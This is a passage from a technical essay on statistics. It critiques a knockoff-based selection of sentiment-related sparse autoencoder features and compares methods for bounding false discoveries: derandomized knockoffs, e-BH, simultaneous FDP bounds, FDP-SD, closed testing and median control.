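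In simulations by Liao and colleagues, skewed variables sometimes pushed the false discovery rate above its target. The target was 10%, and the copies matched only the variables' covariances. With normally distributed variables, the rate was at most 10% for every method and setting. In a matching set of simulations with gamma-distributed variables, which are never negative and have a long right tail, it ranged from 5% to 30%. Liao and colleagues used the cutoff rule without the "+1", so their figures do not carry over directly to Enkhbayar's study. But they used the same rule for both kinds of variable, so the rule alone does not explain the difference, and rarely active SAE features are usually much more skewed than these gamma variables. Xu and colleagues describe a method for non-Gaussian variables that trains a neural network to generate the copies.

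Gaussian copies can also lead to an empty list. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* compares methods on 89 candidate SAE features from GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. A method based on e-values, which measure evidence against a null hypothesis, selected six features at a 5% target. Knockoffs with a Gaussian fit selected none. This may be partly because the knockoff+ rule needs at least 20 features for a nonempty list at a 5% target.

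Even if the features had been Gaussian, Enkhbayar would have had to estimate their covariance matrix. He estimated its 131,328 distinct entries from the same 4,096 sentences that he used for selection. With so few sentences per feature, the estimate is noisy. If the features were uncorrelated Gaussian variables with variance 1, every eigenvalue of the true matrix would be 1, but those of the estimated matrix would range from about 0.4 to 1.8. Enkhbayar added a small constant to the diagonal, which stabilises the calculation but does not remove the error. More text, even unlabelled, would have reduced the error.

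A simulation could measure the combined effect of these approximations. A researcher would keep the real SAE activations, choose some features to be relevant, and generate artificial labels from those features alone. Running the whole procedure on many such data sets would show how often it selects irrelevant features. The result would depend on how the researcher generated the labels, but it would be more informative than the theoretical guarantee.

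Enkhbayar also ran the analysis only once, with a fixed random seed. Other researchers can reproduce the same 129 features, but a single run doesn't show whether another set of knockoff copies would lead to a similar list. He predicts that the selected features should replicate on new data from the same source, but the study doesn't test this.

### Human labels and the model's behaviour

Enkhbayar often describes the selected features as "genuine computational patterns", but the outcome in his analysis was the label that people gave each text, not the model's output. The model did not have to classify the reviews as positive or negative. A feature could be selected because it responds to words such as "awful", even if nothing later in the model uses it. Features in an untrained network could be selected for the same reason, as the experiment on BERT with random weights suggests.

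The classifier's reported accuracy of 77.4% does not settle the question either, because Enkhbayar measured it on the sentences he had used to train the classifier. He also attributes this accuracy to two different classifiers, one using only the selected features (in a figure caption) and one using all 512 features and their copies, or 1,024 variables (in the results section).

Which of these is correct matters because a classifier with many variables can fit its training data by chance. If the labels were random and the variables pure noise, a simple least-squares classifier would still label about 72% of the 4,096 training sentences correctly with 1,024 variables, and about 57% with 129. Enkhbayar's penalty would reduce this overfitting by an unknown amount. An accuracy of 77.4% is therefore good evidence of a connection with sentiment if the classifier used 129 features, but much weaker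 evidence if it used 1,024 variables. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided this problem.

Enkhbayar recognises the most important limit on his conclusions, which is that the method finds features statistically associated with the task but not necessarily causally important. He suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. Guo and colleagues make the same point when they cite his study, writing that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of an intervention.

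## How widely the false proportion varies between knockoff runs

The estimate of 12 null features on Enkhbayar's list comes from a single run of model-X knockoffs. A second run could have turned out differently for two reasons. New sentences would have produced different activations and labels, and a new random draw would have produced different knockoff copies even for the same sentences. The variance of the FDP has a part for each:

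Var(FDP) = E[Var(FDP | data)] + Var(E[FDP | data]).

The variance of the false proportion has two parts. The first is the variance from redrawing the knockoff copies while the data stay fixed, averaged over possible data sets. The second is the variance between data sets after averaging the false proportion over the copies for each data set. Repeating the analysis on the same sentences with new copies can reduce only the first part.

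### Repetitions with new data

Luo and colleagues measured the two parts together in a simulation where they knew which variables were relevant. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 1,000 observations of 1,000 mildly correlated variables, generated an outcome from 60 of them, and made new copies. With a target of 20%, the FDP averaged 19.8% but was well above 20% in some individual runs. They show the spread in a histogram but do not give a standard deviation.

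Their second example uses real measurements from mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins from fragments called peptides. Researchers match each measured spectrum against a database of real peptides and another of shuffled decoys, then count decoy wins much as the knockoff method counts knockoff wins. The sample was a mixture of 18 purified proteins, which have 463 peptides in the database. Luo and colleagues added to the database 29,379 peptides from a bacterium that was not in the sample, so any bacterial peptide on a list was a false discovery.

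Over 900 runs with a target of 5%, the FDP averaged 4.7% but was again sometimes far above the target. The runs paired each of nine sets of spectra with 100 random decoy databases, so they show well how the FDP varies with new decoys, but nine sets are too few to show much about how it varies with new data.

The FDP varied less when the lists were longer. In simulated spectrum data, Luo and colleagues increased the number of spectra from 500 to 2,000 and then to 10,000, and the spread shrank each time. It also shrank when they kept 2,000 spectra but gave more of them a correct match in the database.

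### Null features before the twelfth knockoff win

A coin-flip calculation gives a rough idea of the spread for Enkhbayar's 129 features. His cutoff fell just before the 12th knockoff win. Suppose he had instead decided in advance to go through the features in decreasing order of |W|, select those with a positive W, and stop at the 12th negative one. Suppose also that the copies are valid, null features are plentiful, and only null features produce knockoff wins.

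The sign of W is then a fair coin flip for each null feature. The number of null features selected is the number of heads before the 12th tail, which follows a negative binomial distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation √(2 × 12), or about 4.9. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (Ren, Wei and Candès, 2020) uses the same distribution to analyze a version of knockoffs that stops at a preset number of knockoff wins.

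Under these favourable assumptions, about 42% of repetitions would select 13 or more null features, enough to put the FDP of a 129-feature list above 10%. The 95th percentile is 21 null features, or 16% of the list, and 4% of repetitions would select four or fewer.

These figures illustrate the variation but are not a valid bound on the FDP of Enkhbayar's list. The calculation assumes a cutoff fixed in advance, but his depended on the data. When several null features in a row happen to have a positive W, the list grows, the estimated FDP falls, and the rule may continue further down. The rule therefore tends to stop where unusually many null features have a positive W by chance. The calculation also assumes valid copies, and Gaussian copies of sparse SAE activations are not valid. On the other hand, if some of the 11 knockoff wins came from relevant features, the list probably contains fewer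 null features than calculated. The length of the list would also change between repetitions, so dividing by 129 is only approximate.

The FDP varies less between runs when the list is longer, as in Storey's model of independent tests. The table assumes a 10% target and a procedure that stops at the kth knockoff win, where k is a tenth of the list's length.

| Features on the list | Stop at knockoff win | Standard deviation of the FDP | Chance of an FDP above 10% | Chance of an FDP above 20% |
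|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2nd | 10.0 percentage points | 31% | 11% |
| 100 | 10th | 4.5 percentage points | 41% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100th | 1.4 percentage points | 47% | Practically zero |

For a list of 100, the standard deviation of the false proportion is about 1.5 times the 3.0 percentage points in Storey's model, because the knockoff procedure's stopping point also depends on coin flips.

The calculation can also give an estimate of how much the FDP varies in the simulation with 60 relevant variables, where that figure is missing. If a run finds all 60, a list with an FDP of 20% has 15 null variables. The standard deviation of that count is about 5.5, so FDPs between roughly 14% and 25% would not be unusual.

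### New copies on the same data

According to Ren and colleagues, researchers who run knockoffs repeatedly on one large data set often get lists that overlap but differ. Many then report the variables that appear in a large share of the runs. Like the list from NeuCEPT's 50 combined runs, the resulting list may lack the guarantee that each single run has.

Ren and colleagues proposed a method for combining runs in which each run stops at a preset number of knockoff wins, v, and the final list contains the variables selected in at least half of the runs. The expected number of null variables on that list is guaranteed to be at most 2v. With 31 runs, the limit falls to v if the probability that a null variable is selected in exactly m runs never increases with m. Ren and colleagues also derived limits on the k-familywise error rate, but the method does not control the false discovery rate.

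### E-values and the e-BH procedure

*Derandomized knockoffs* (Ren and Barber, 2022) presents a way to combine runs that does control the false discovery rate, using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet does not make money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the hypothesis is false. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5% when the null hypothesis is true.

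The e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas introduced, selects from a set of e-values much as BH selects from p-values. For p variables and a target of q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the k-th largest with the threshold p/(q × k).
3. Find the largest k for which the e-value is at or above its threshold, and report the variables with the k largest e-values. If there is no such k, report nothing.

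This is the same as applying BH to the reciprocals of the e-values. But e-BH controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the e-values, whereas BH's guarantee requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence.

Ren and Barber showed that a knockoff run is an e-BH procedure in disguise. If N is the number of knockoff wins beyond the cutoff, every selected variable gets the e-value

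e = p/(1 + N),

and every other variable gets zero. In Enkhbayar's study, each of the 129 selected features has an e-value of 512/12, or 42.7. With a target of 10%, a list of 129 requires e-values of at least 512/(0.1 × 129), or 39.7, so all 129 pass. No longer list is possible because the remaining features have e-values of zero. The e-BH procedure therefore returns exactly the list that knockoffs did.

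The knockoff proof shows only that the expected values of these numbers add up to at most p over all the null variables. An individual number need not be an e-value, but this weaker condition is enough for the e-BH guarantee.

### Averaging over many sets of copies

An average of several e-values for the same hypothesis is also an e-value, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This holds even when the e-values depend on one another, as they do when they come from the same data. P-values lack this property. The weaker condition on the sum also holds after averaging, for the same reason.

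Derandomized knockoffs use this fact by averaging each variable's e-values over many knockoff runs, each with a newly drawn set of copies. The researcher then applies the e-BH procedure once to the averages. A variable selected in every run keeps a high average, while one selected in only a few runs ends up close to zero. As the number of runs grows, the averages settle on values that depend only on the data, and the list of selected variables stops changing.

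The individual runs usually need a stricter target than the final list. Suppose every run on Enkhbayar's 512 features had 11 knockoff wins and selected the same 117 features, plus 12 others that changed from run to run. Each of the 117 would have an average e-value of 42.7. The e-BH procedure requires at least 43.8 for a list of 117, so it would report nothing, even though all the runs agreed on those features.

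Ren and Barber recommend running knockoffs at half the final target, which worked well in their simulations. If each run at 5% had five knockoff wins and selected the same 117 features plus six others, the 117 would have e-values of 512/6, or 85.3, and would all pass easily at the final target of 10%.

### Gains in stability and losses in power

Ren and Barber simulated 100 data sets for each setting and applied each method 20 times to every data set, to separate the effect of the copies from that of the data. Their measure of variability is zero if a method always selects the same variables from a given data set, and about one if it selects them at random. Derandomizing with 50 sets of copies substantially reduced this measure, though Ren and Barber show the size of the reduction only in graphs.

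The average FDP also fell well below the 10% target. Derandomized knockoffs found about as many relevant variables as ordinary knockoffs when effects were reasonably strong, but fewer when they were weak.

They then looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to the drug lopinavir, using 1,840 virus samples and 219 mutations. They ran each method 50 times on the same data, and each derandomized run used 100 sets of copies. Ordinary knockoffs selected many of the mutations in only some of the runs, whereas derandomized knockoffs selected nearly every mutation in either almost all runs or almost none.

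| | Ordinary knockoffs | Derandomized knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mutations selected | 77.0 | 63.5 |
| Mutations selected in more than half of runs | 74 | 63 |
| Of these, listed in a reference database | 39 | 38 |

The 74 mutations selected by ordinary knockoffs include all 63 selected by derandomized knockoffs. Only one of the other 11 was in the database. This suggests that derandomizing mostly removed false discoveries, though a mutation missing from the database may still affect resistance.

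Later work has found larger losses of power. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, trace them to a step in the e-BH proof. That step is exact if each null variable's e-value is either zero or equal to the threshold for the final list. The e-values from a single knockoff run nearly meet this condition, but averages over several runs take many values in between. The error rate then falls further below the target, and e-BH misses relevant variables. Averaging more runs makes the list more stable but tends to make this problem worse.

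In one simulation, 9 of 200 variables were relevant and the target false discovery rate was 10%. Ordinary knockoffs already perform poorly here because they must select either no variables or at least ten. Derandomized knockoffs with 10 or 30 sets of copies found almost none of the relevant variables when the individual runs used a target of 10% or higher.

Lee and Ren's remedy, conditional calibration, uses the known distribution of the variables. For each variable, the researcher repeatedly redraws its values given the other variables, keeps the outcomes unchanged, and reruns the whole derandomized procedure. These reruns show what e-values the variable would get if it were null, and therefore how far the researcher can raise its real e-value without breaking the guarantee.

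The exact form of this method never shortens the list. In the simulation with nine relevant variables, the method found nearly all of them when their effects were strong. It requires much more computation, however, and because the number of reruns is limited, Lee and Ren allow the false discovery rate to exceed the target, by up to one percentage point in these simulations.

Derandomized knockoffs also handle correlated variables poorly, which matters for SAE features. Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, simulated outcomes from real data on 1,000 genetic variants in 292 tomato varieties. Derandomized knockoffs gave unstable results when 60 variants were relevant and found none of the relevant variants when there were 80.

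Sun and colleagues also analyzed HIV drug resistance but, unlike Ren and Barber, found derandomized knockoffs overly conservative and unstable. It is unclear why the studies disagree, but Sun and colleagues used 50 sets of copies instead of 100 and may have prepared the data differently. The example with 117 features suggests another possible reason, which is that a small change in the copies can switch the result between a long list and an empty one when many averages lie close to the threshold.

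Their own method, FDR Stabilizer, avoids this threshold. It ranks the variables by their combined scores over all runs and reports as many of the top-ranked ones as an average run selected. In their experiments, it gave more stable lists and found more relevant variables. But its guarantee is weaker because it controls the false discovery rate only in large samples, and only if the scores rank relevant variables above null ones reliably enough.

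### Stable lists with false findings

A list that no longer changes with the copies can still have a high FDP, because every run uses the same data. If a null SAE feature happens to be associated with the sentiment labels in Enkhbayar's 4,096 sentences, beyond what the other features explain, it will tend to score higher than its copy in each run. Averaging over the runs will keep it on the list, and the agreement between them will make it look better supported than it is.

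A list that is stable across runs can still have a high FDP. The BH procedure uses no random copies, so it always returns the same list from the same data. Yet in the earlier example with 110 components, half of its list was false in 18% of repetitions. Ren and Barber's theorem also limits only the average FDP over new data sets. In simulations, their derandomized lists had a lower average FDP than ordinary knockoff lists, so very high values are probably less common.

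Rerunning Enkhbayar's analysis with 50 new random seeds would show which of the 129 features were selected because of one particular draw of the knockoff copies. To find features that were selected because of chance patterns in the sample, a researcher would need to repeat the analysis on new sentences.

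## Procedures that bound the false proportion in one study

Averaging over many sets of knockoff copies makes a list more stable, but the guarantee still applies to the average FDP. Other procedures limit the FDP of the list that a study reports. They support statements such as "with 95% confidence, at most 20% of these components are null".

If a researcher repeated the study many times and stated a 95% limit on the FDP each time, at least 95% of those statements would be correct. In the other repetitions, the FDP could be anything up to 100%. If 100 laboratories each studied a behaviour to which no component was relevant, about five could still publish an entirely false list with a low stated limit on its FDP. A 95% limit is still a much stronger guarantee than a limit on the average FDP, because a 95% limit of 10% allows the FDP to exceed 10% in only one repetition in 20.

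### Limits set in advance and limits for every list

Some procedures require the researcher to choose a limit on the FDP before seeing the results. For example, the researcher may ask for an FDP of at most 10% with 95% confidence, and the procedure returns one list of discoveries, which may be empty. The guarantee covers only that list, so the researcher cannot try several limits and pick the best result.

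Simultaneous bounds remove this restriction. They assign an upper limit to every list the researcher might report, and with 95% confidence all of these limits are correct at once:

P(FDP(R) ≤ limit(R) for every list R) ≥ 95%.

If all the limits are correct, so is the limit for whichever list the researcher chooses, whatever the reason for the choice. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2016) write in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that a researcher can study the data, pick a set of interest and revise that choice as often as desired. This suits interpretability research, where people usually look at the features before deciding which ones to write about. But the limit for any particular list tends to be looser than if the researcher had committed to that list's selection rule beforehand.

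### The Katsevich–Ramdas bound

Katsevich and Ramdas derived simultaneous bounds from the same quantities that FDR procedures already calculate. For knockoffs, let N be the number of knockoff wins beyond some cutoff. With confidence 1 − α, the number of null variables selected at that cutoff is at most

⌊c × (1 + N)⌋, where c = log(1/α) / log(2 − α),

and this holds for all possible cutoffs at once. The brackets mean rounding down, which is allowed because the number of null variables is a whole number. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and c is about 4.49. The researcher therefore takes the usual knockoff estimate of the number of null variables, 1 + N, and multiplies it by roughly four and a half.

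We can describe the proof as a betting game that goes down the ranking from the largest |W| and uses only the null variables. A researcher could not do this, but it is allowed in a proof. The fortune starts at 1. Each positive W multiplies it by 1.95, and each negative W multiplies it by 0.05. The two signs are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.95 + 0.05)/2 = 1 and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fortune that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

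If the bound fails at some cutoff, the list there contains more than 4.49 × (1 + N) null variables. Since 1.95 to the power 4.49 is 20, their positive signs have multiplied the fortune by more than 20 to the power 1 + N. Each null variable with a negative W has divided it by 20, and there are at most N of those, so the fortune is above 20. The probability that this happens at any point in the ranking is at most 5%, so with 95% confidence the bound is correct at every cutoff.

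The proof of FDR control for knockoffs takes an average at the point where the procedure stops. Ville's inequality instead bounds the probability that the fortune ever reaches 20 along the whole ranking, so the resulting bound applies wherever the researcher stops, and for whatever reason. Katsevich and Ramdas point out that applying Ville's inequality to the older FDR proof also gives a simultaneous bound, but with a factor of 1/α, which is 20 instead of 4.49.

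### The bound for the 129 features

Enkhbayar's list of 129 sentiment features has 11 knockoff wins beyond its cutoff. The 95% bound is therefore

4.49 × (1 + 11) = 53.8,

or 53 null features after rounding down. That is 41% of the list. If the knockoff copies were valid, Enkhbayar could have written that, with 95% confidence, at most 41% of the 129 features are null, or equivalently that at least 76 are relevant. The claim that at most 10% are false positives has no such support. With the older factor of 20, the bound would be 240 null features in a list of 129, which says nothing.

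The 41% figure is an upper limit. The best estimate from the knockoff wins is still about 12 null features, or 9%.

Through a step called interpolation, the bound also extends to lists that do not correspond to any cutoff. Suppose Enkhbayar had added ten features from below the cutoff because they looked interesting. In the worst case all ten would be null, so at most 63 of the 139 features, or 45%, would be null. Shortening the list can weaken the bound much more. If he had picked six favourites from the original 129, all six could be among the up to 53 null features, and the bound would be 100%. A small selection has a useful bound only if it comes from the very top of the ranking. If the 40 highest-scoring features included no knockoff win, at most four of them would be null, so at least two of any six chosen from those 40 would be relevant.

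Interpolation might also lower the 41% figure. If several of the 11 wins were clustered near the cutoff, a bound calculated just above them in the ranking, plus the small number of features between that point and the cutoff, could be smaller than 53. Enkhbayar does not report where in the ranking the wins occurred.

### Limits on the number of null features

Much of the gap between 9% and 41% comes from allowing any cutoff. Janson and Su (2015), in *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs*, avoid this by fixing the stopping point. Their procedure goes down the ranking until the v-th knockoff win and selects every variable with a positive W above it. The number of null variables selected is then at worst distributed like the number of heads before the v-th tail in a series of fair coin flips. Relevant variables that lose to their copies only make the procedure stop sooner.

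This controls the k-familywise error rate. For instance, stopping at the fourth win keeps the probability of selecting ten or more null variables below 5%.

Enkhbayar's cutoff fell just before the 12th win, so this rule would have selected the same 129 features. If he had committed to it before calculating any W, the 95th percentile from the earlier coin-flip calculation (21 null features, or 16% of the list) would have been a valid 95% limit. The only difference is that he would have given up the freedom to stop elsewhere.

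*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) applied a limit of this type to SAE features. Carlson studies the texts rather than the model, and uses SAE features from layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B model as a ready-made catalogue of concepts. A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on at least one word.

Carlson's first data set came from an experiment in which 1,033 participants read a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. For one group, the tweet cited a news article as a reason for joining, which gave the person "social cover". The other group saw the tweet without this reason. Participants then explained in their own words why they thought the person had joined. Carlson tested 12,005 features for a difference between the two groups.

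These features are correlated in complicated ways, so he estimated their joint behaviour by simulation. In each round, the simulation multiplies each text's deviation from the average by random noise, recalculates all 12,005 statistics and records the k-th largest. After 10,000 rounds, the 95th percentile of the recorded values becomes the cutoff. If all the features were null, about one study in 20 would have k or more statistics above that cutoff.

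With k = 1, which allows no false findings, two features passed. Both respond to mentions of articles, a pattern the original researchers had already noticed by counting phrases. Eleven features passed with k = 5, including one for prestigious authors or institutions. Another, for words that express uncertainty, was less common in the group with social cover. The probability of five or more false findings is at most 5%, so with 95% confidence at most four of the 11 features (36%) are null.

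That limit is less reassuring than it looks, because it allows all four of the more novel findings to be null. The other seven of the 11 features concern articles or reading them.

Carlson's second example shows that a tight bound on false findings can be uninformative if the null hypothesis is too easy to reject. He analysed 503 answers to the prompt "High inflation is caused by...", again with k = 5, and 818 of 3,915 features passed. The bound of at most four false findings is 0.5% of those 818. But the null hypothesis was that a feature has zero probability of appearing in an answer. A feature that appears in even one answer cannot have zero probability, so every feature that was active in the data was bound to be a true discovery. The informative results are the confidence intervals he also reports. For example, one shows that a feature for rising prices appears in between 39% and 55%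 of answers.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit of many texts and for small k. The theory requires the fifth power of the logarithm of (texts × features) to be small compared with the number of texts, but in the first example it is about 1,100 times the number of texts. Such conditions are often stricter than a method needs in practice, so this does not show that the cutoff was wrong, but a simulation with known null features would be a useful check. Carlson notes that the theory does not yet cover limits on the FDP, because the permitted number of errors would then have to grow with the list.

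### FDP-SD

A limit on the number of null features is awkward when the researcher cannot predict how long the list will be. Four false findings are trivial in a list of 818 and serious in a list of 11. FDP-SD, the procedure of Luo and colleagues, takes a percentage instead. The "SD" stands for stepdown, meaning that it starts at the top of the ranking and works downwards. With a limit of 10% and 95% confidence, it works as follows:

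1. Rank the variables by |W|, from largest to smallest.
2. For each position i in the ranking, calculate the largest number of knockoff wins that would still be convincing evidence of an FDP of at most 10% among the variables selected so far.
3. Begin at the first position where zero wins would be convincing. Move down one position at a time, comparing the actual number of wins with the permitted number.
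4. Stop just before the first position where there are too many wins, and report all variables above that point with a positive W. If there are too many wins at the starting position, report nothing.

The second step is a coin-flip calculation. Suppose there are five knockoff wins by position 140, which leaves 135 selected variables. For the FDP to exceed 10%, at least 14 of the 135 would have to be null. In the worst case the five wins are null too, so 19 null variables would have produced only five negative signs. The probability of five or fewer tails in 19 fair coin flips is 3.2%, which is below the 5% limit. With six wins, the same reasoning gives six or fewer tails in 20 flips, which has a probability of 5.8%. The procedure therefore permits at most five wins at this position.

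The table shows the earliest position at which the procedure tolerates each number of wins.

| Knockoff wins so far | Earliest permitted position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 61 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 3 | 93 |
| 4 | 114 |
| 5 | 125 |
| 6 | 146 |

Enkhbayar's ranking had 11 wins in the top 140, more than twice the permitted number. The procedure would have needed at least 210 selected features to certify a list with 11 wins.

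FDP-SD would therefore have stopped earlier in the ranking and returned a shorter list, or an empty one. A single knockoff win in the top 40 positions leads to an empty list. Enkhbayar's strongest knockoff win had a W of −0.445, so the procedure would have reported any features only if at least 40 scored above 0.445. He does not say how many did.

### Closed testing

All of these bounds are versions of closed testing, a general method that statisticians developed in the 1970s to limit the chance of even one false finding. In 2011, Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari showed that it also yields simultaneous bounds on the FDP.

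The method tests groups of hypotheses. Three components A, B and C form seven groups: the three together, the three pairs and the three single components. For each group, the researcher tests the claim that all of its members are null. The researcher can use the Simes test, which rejects this claim if the BH procedure, applied to the group with a 5% target, would report anything. Closed testing rejects the claim for a group only if the test rejects it for that group and for every larger group that contains it.

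Suppose the p-values are 0.028 for A, 0.032 for B and 0.20 for C.

| Claim | Simes test at 5% | Closed testing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are all null | Rejected | Rejected |
| A and B are both null | Rejected | Rejected |
| A and C are both null | Not rejected | Not rejected |
| B and C are both null | Not rejected | Not rejected |
| A is null | Rejected | Not rejected |
| B is null | Rejected | Not rejected |
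| C is null | Not rejected | Not rejected |

Closed testing does not reject the claim that A is null, because the test of the pair A and C did not reject the claim that both are null. The same goes for B. But closed testing does reject the claim that A and B are both null. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least one of the two is relevant, but not which one. With the same confidence, the FDP of a list of A and B is at most 50%.

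Closed testing bounds the number of null components in any list by the size of the largest group within the list that it fails to reject. The bounds hold for all lists at once as long as one test is right, the test of the group of all truly null components. That test wrongly rejects the group with a probability of at most 5%. If it does not reject the group, closed testing cannot reject any part of it. The null components in any list are part of that group, so the bound is at least as large as their true number.

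A confidence bound on the false proportion in one study can be much higher than the BH target, which applies only to the average. In the earlier example with ten invented p-values, BH with a 10% target selected five components. Closed testing with Simes tests gives an upper bound of four null components among those five (80%) at 95% confidence, and three (60%) at 90% confidence.

Closed testing works better on longer lists. Goeman and colleagues proved that if a researcher runs BH with a target of α × q, closed testing guarantees with confidence 1 − α that the FDP is at most q, and the guaranteed limit is often lower. They also showed that, with independent tests and enough signal, the method keeps its ability to detect relevant components as the number of tests grows, unlike Bonferroni. It does so because, in large studies, many of its results, like the one about A and B, show that a group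 contains relevant components without identifying them. The Simes test requires the same kind of independence or positive dependence between p-values as BH.

With 512 features there are about 10^154 groups, far too many to test. Goeman and colleagues found a shortcut that gives exactly the same answer as testing every group, in about the time it takes to sort the p-values.

### Closed testing with knockoffs

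*Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (2019) showed that any method for bounding the false discovery proportion with a given confidence either is a form of closed testing or can be improved by one. Li, Maathuis and Goeman (2022), in *Simultaneous false discovery proportion bounds via knockoffs and closed testing*, used this connection to improve the Katsevich–Ramdas bound.

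Their tests use only the signs of W. If every variable in a group is null, the signs are fair coin flips, so too many positive signs among the variables with the largest |W| are evidence that at least one variable is not null. Five positive signs in a group of five are enough to reject the hypothesis that all five are null, because they would occur with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. Four out of four would occur with probability 6.3%, so no sign-based test at the 5% level can reject this hypothesis for a group of fewer than five. Knockoffs therefore cannot show with 95% confidence that any particular variable is relevant, however large its W, or rule out that up to four variables in a list are null. Since four is 10% of 40, no list shorter than 40 can have a 95% limit of 10%.

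Li and colleagues proved that the Katsevich–Ramdas bound with interpolation is a special case of their method. They also found that the bound is slightly looser than necessary. In a setting with 1,000 variables, its limits were all correct with a probability of about 96.3%, when only 95% was required. By using the extra 1.3 percentage points, they obtained limits that are never larger and often smaller. In simulations with 200 variables, the gain was greatest when many variables were relevant and had weak effects. When few variables were relevant and had strong effects, all the methods gave similar limits.

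A further refinement made almost no difference in most of these simulations, which suggests that little more can be gained from the signs alone. The revised limit for Enkhbayar's list would probably be somewhat below 41%, but calculating it properly requires the order of the signs.

### Control of the median

A researcher can choose a confidence level below 95%. Hemerik (2025), in *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion*, recommends 50% as an option when stricter procedures yield too few discoveries. The FDP is then guaranteed to stay within the limit in at least half of all repetitions, so the limit applies to the median FDP. This is similar to controlling the false discovery rate, which limits the mean FDP.

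In a knockoff analysis, null variables are equally likely to have positive and negative signs. If the cutoff is fixed in advance, the list therefore contains no more null variables than there are knockoff wins in at least half of all repetitions, so the number of wins is an upper limit on the null variables with 50% confidence. If Enkhbayar had fixed his cutoff of 0.158 beforehand, the limit would be 11 null features out of 129, or 8.5%. Because he chose the cutoff from the data, he would need a bound that holds for all cutoffs. At 50% confidence, the Katsevich–Ramdas factor is 1.71, which gives a limit of 20 null features, or 16%.

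FDP-SD also becomes much more lenient at 50% confidence. With a limit of 10%, it only requires knockoff wins to number at most a tenth of the selected variables at every position in the ranking. Enkhbayar's 11 wins and 129 features satisfy this at his cutoff, but the procedure would have reached that cutoff only if all the positions above it also met the requirement.

Hemerik proposes new procedures for other kinds of test statistics. These procedures count how many statistics lie equally far from zero on the wrong side. They allow the statistics of true null hypotheses to be correlated, as long as flipping all their signs together leaves their joint distribution unchanged, which would be useful for SAE features. But Hemerik designed them for studies where most null hypotheses are expected to be false, such as tests that a new crop is as safe as existing ones, and they have little power elsewhere.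 In a search through thousands of features for a few relevant ones, most null hypotheses are expected to be true.

Controlling the median FDP does not limit how high the FDP can be in the worse half of outcomes. If a procedure's lists were wholly false in 49% of repetitions and wholly true in the rest, its median FDP would be 0% and its false discovery rate would be 49%. Median control is a reasonable basis for choosing features to study further, but it is weak support for a published claim about one list, because the limit may be wrong half of the time.

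### The price in discoveries

Katsevich and Ramdas measured how much requiring higher confidence reduces the number of discoveries, using data from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health records for half a million people. An earlier study had used knockoffs to find regions of the genome associated with eight traits, with a 10% target for the false discovery rate. Katsevich and Ramdas used the same knockoff statistics to count how many regions they could report with 95% confidence at three limits on the false discovery proportion.

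| Trait | FDR at most 10% | FDP at most 20% | FDP at most 10% | FDP at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3,284 | 2,175 | 1,670 | 1,096 |
| Body mass index | 1,804 | 1,158 | 749 | 496 |
| Platelet count | 1,460 | 1,071 | 813 | 539 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 722 | 460 | 323 | 202 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 514 | 295 | 100 | 0 |
| Hypothyroidism | 212 | 138 | 83 | 0 |
| Respiratory disease | 176 | 111 | 83 | 0 |
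| Diabetes | 50 | 44 | 0 | 0 |

For platelet count, limiting the false proportion to 10% with confidence, rather than on average, reduces the list from 1,460 regions to 813. But the simultaneous bound also lets the researcher examine other lists. For example, it limits the false proportion among the top 270 regions to 1.5%.

For diabetes, none of the 50 listed regions remain. A limit of 10% requires at least 40 selected regions before the first knockoff win, or at least 80 before the second, and the diabetes ranking met neither condition. Interpretability studies often report lists of about this length or shorter, so many could not establish a 10% limit with confidence even if every component they reported were relevant.

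FDP-SD usually loses fewer correct detections. In the simulated spectrum data of Luo and colleagues, it typically found 3.6% fewer correct matches than the ordinary procedure did with its FDR target set to the same percentage. At 99% confidence the loss was 5.7%. In the real data with 18 known proteins, where the limit was 5% and the confidence 95%, the median loss was 6.7% of the correctly detected peptides. The FDP exceeded the limit in 36 of 900 runs (4%), within the permitted 5%, although these runs reused the same nine sets of spectra.

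In the simulations, the Katsevich–Ramdas bound typically found about 7% fewer correct matches than FDP-SD. On the UK Biobank data, with limits of 10% and 20%, FDP-SD reported more regions in 13 of 16 comparisons. FDP-SD is therefore probably the better choice for a researcher who knows in advance which limit matters, while simultaneous bounds are better for one who wants to explore.

Luo and colleagues found that the loss shrinks as the number of discoveries rises, so the loss for a short list may not be as small as the losses in the spectrum data. In the Biobank data, the losses varied widely between traits.

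### What the bounds take for granted

The knockoff bounds, like FDR control, require valid knockoff copies, and a higher confidence level does not relax that requirement. Gaussian copies of rarely active SAE features are not valid, so the 41% limit for Enkhbayar's list depends on a false assumption, and how far the copies are from valid is unknown.

If flawed copies gave each null feature up to a 55% chance of a positive W, whatever the signs of the others, the limit for the 129 features would rise from 41% to 48%. In the betting game, the multipliers of 1.95 and 0.05 could then average 1.095, which favours the gambler, and the factor would have to rise from 4.49 to 5.21 to make the game fair again. With a 60% chance, the limit would be 57%.

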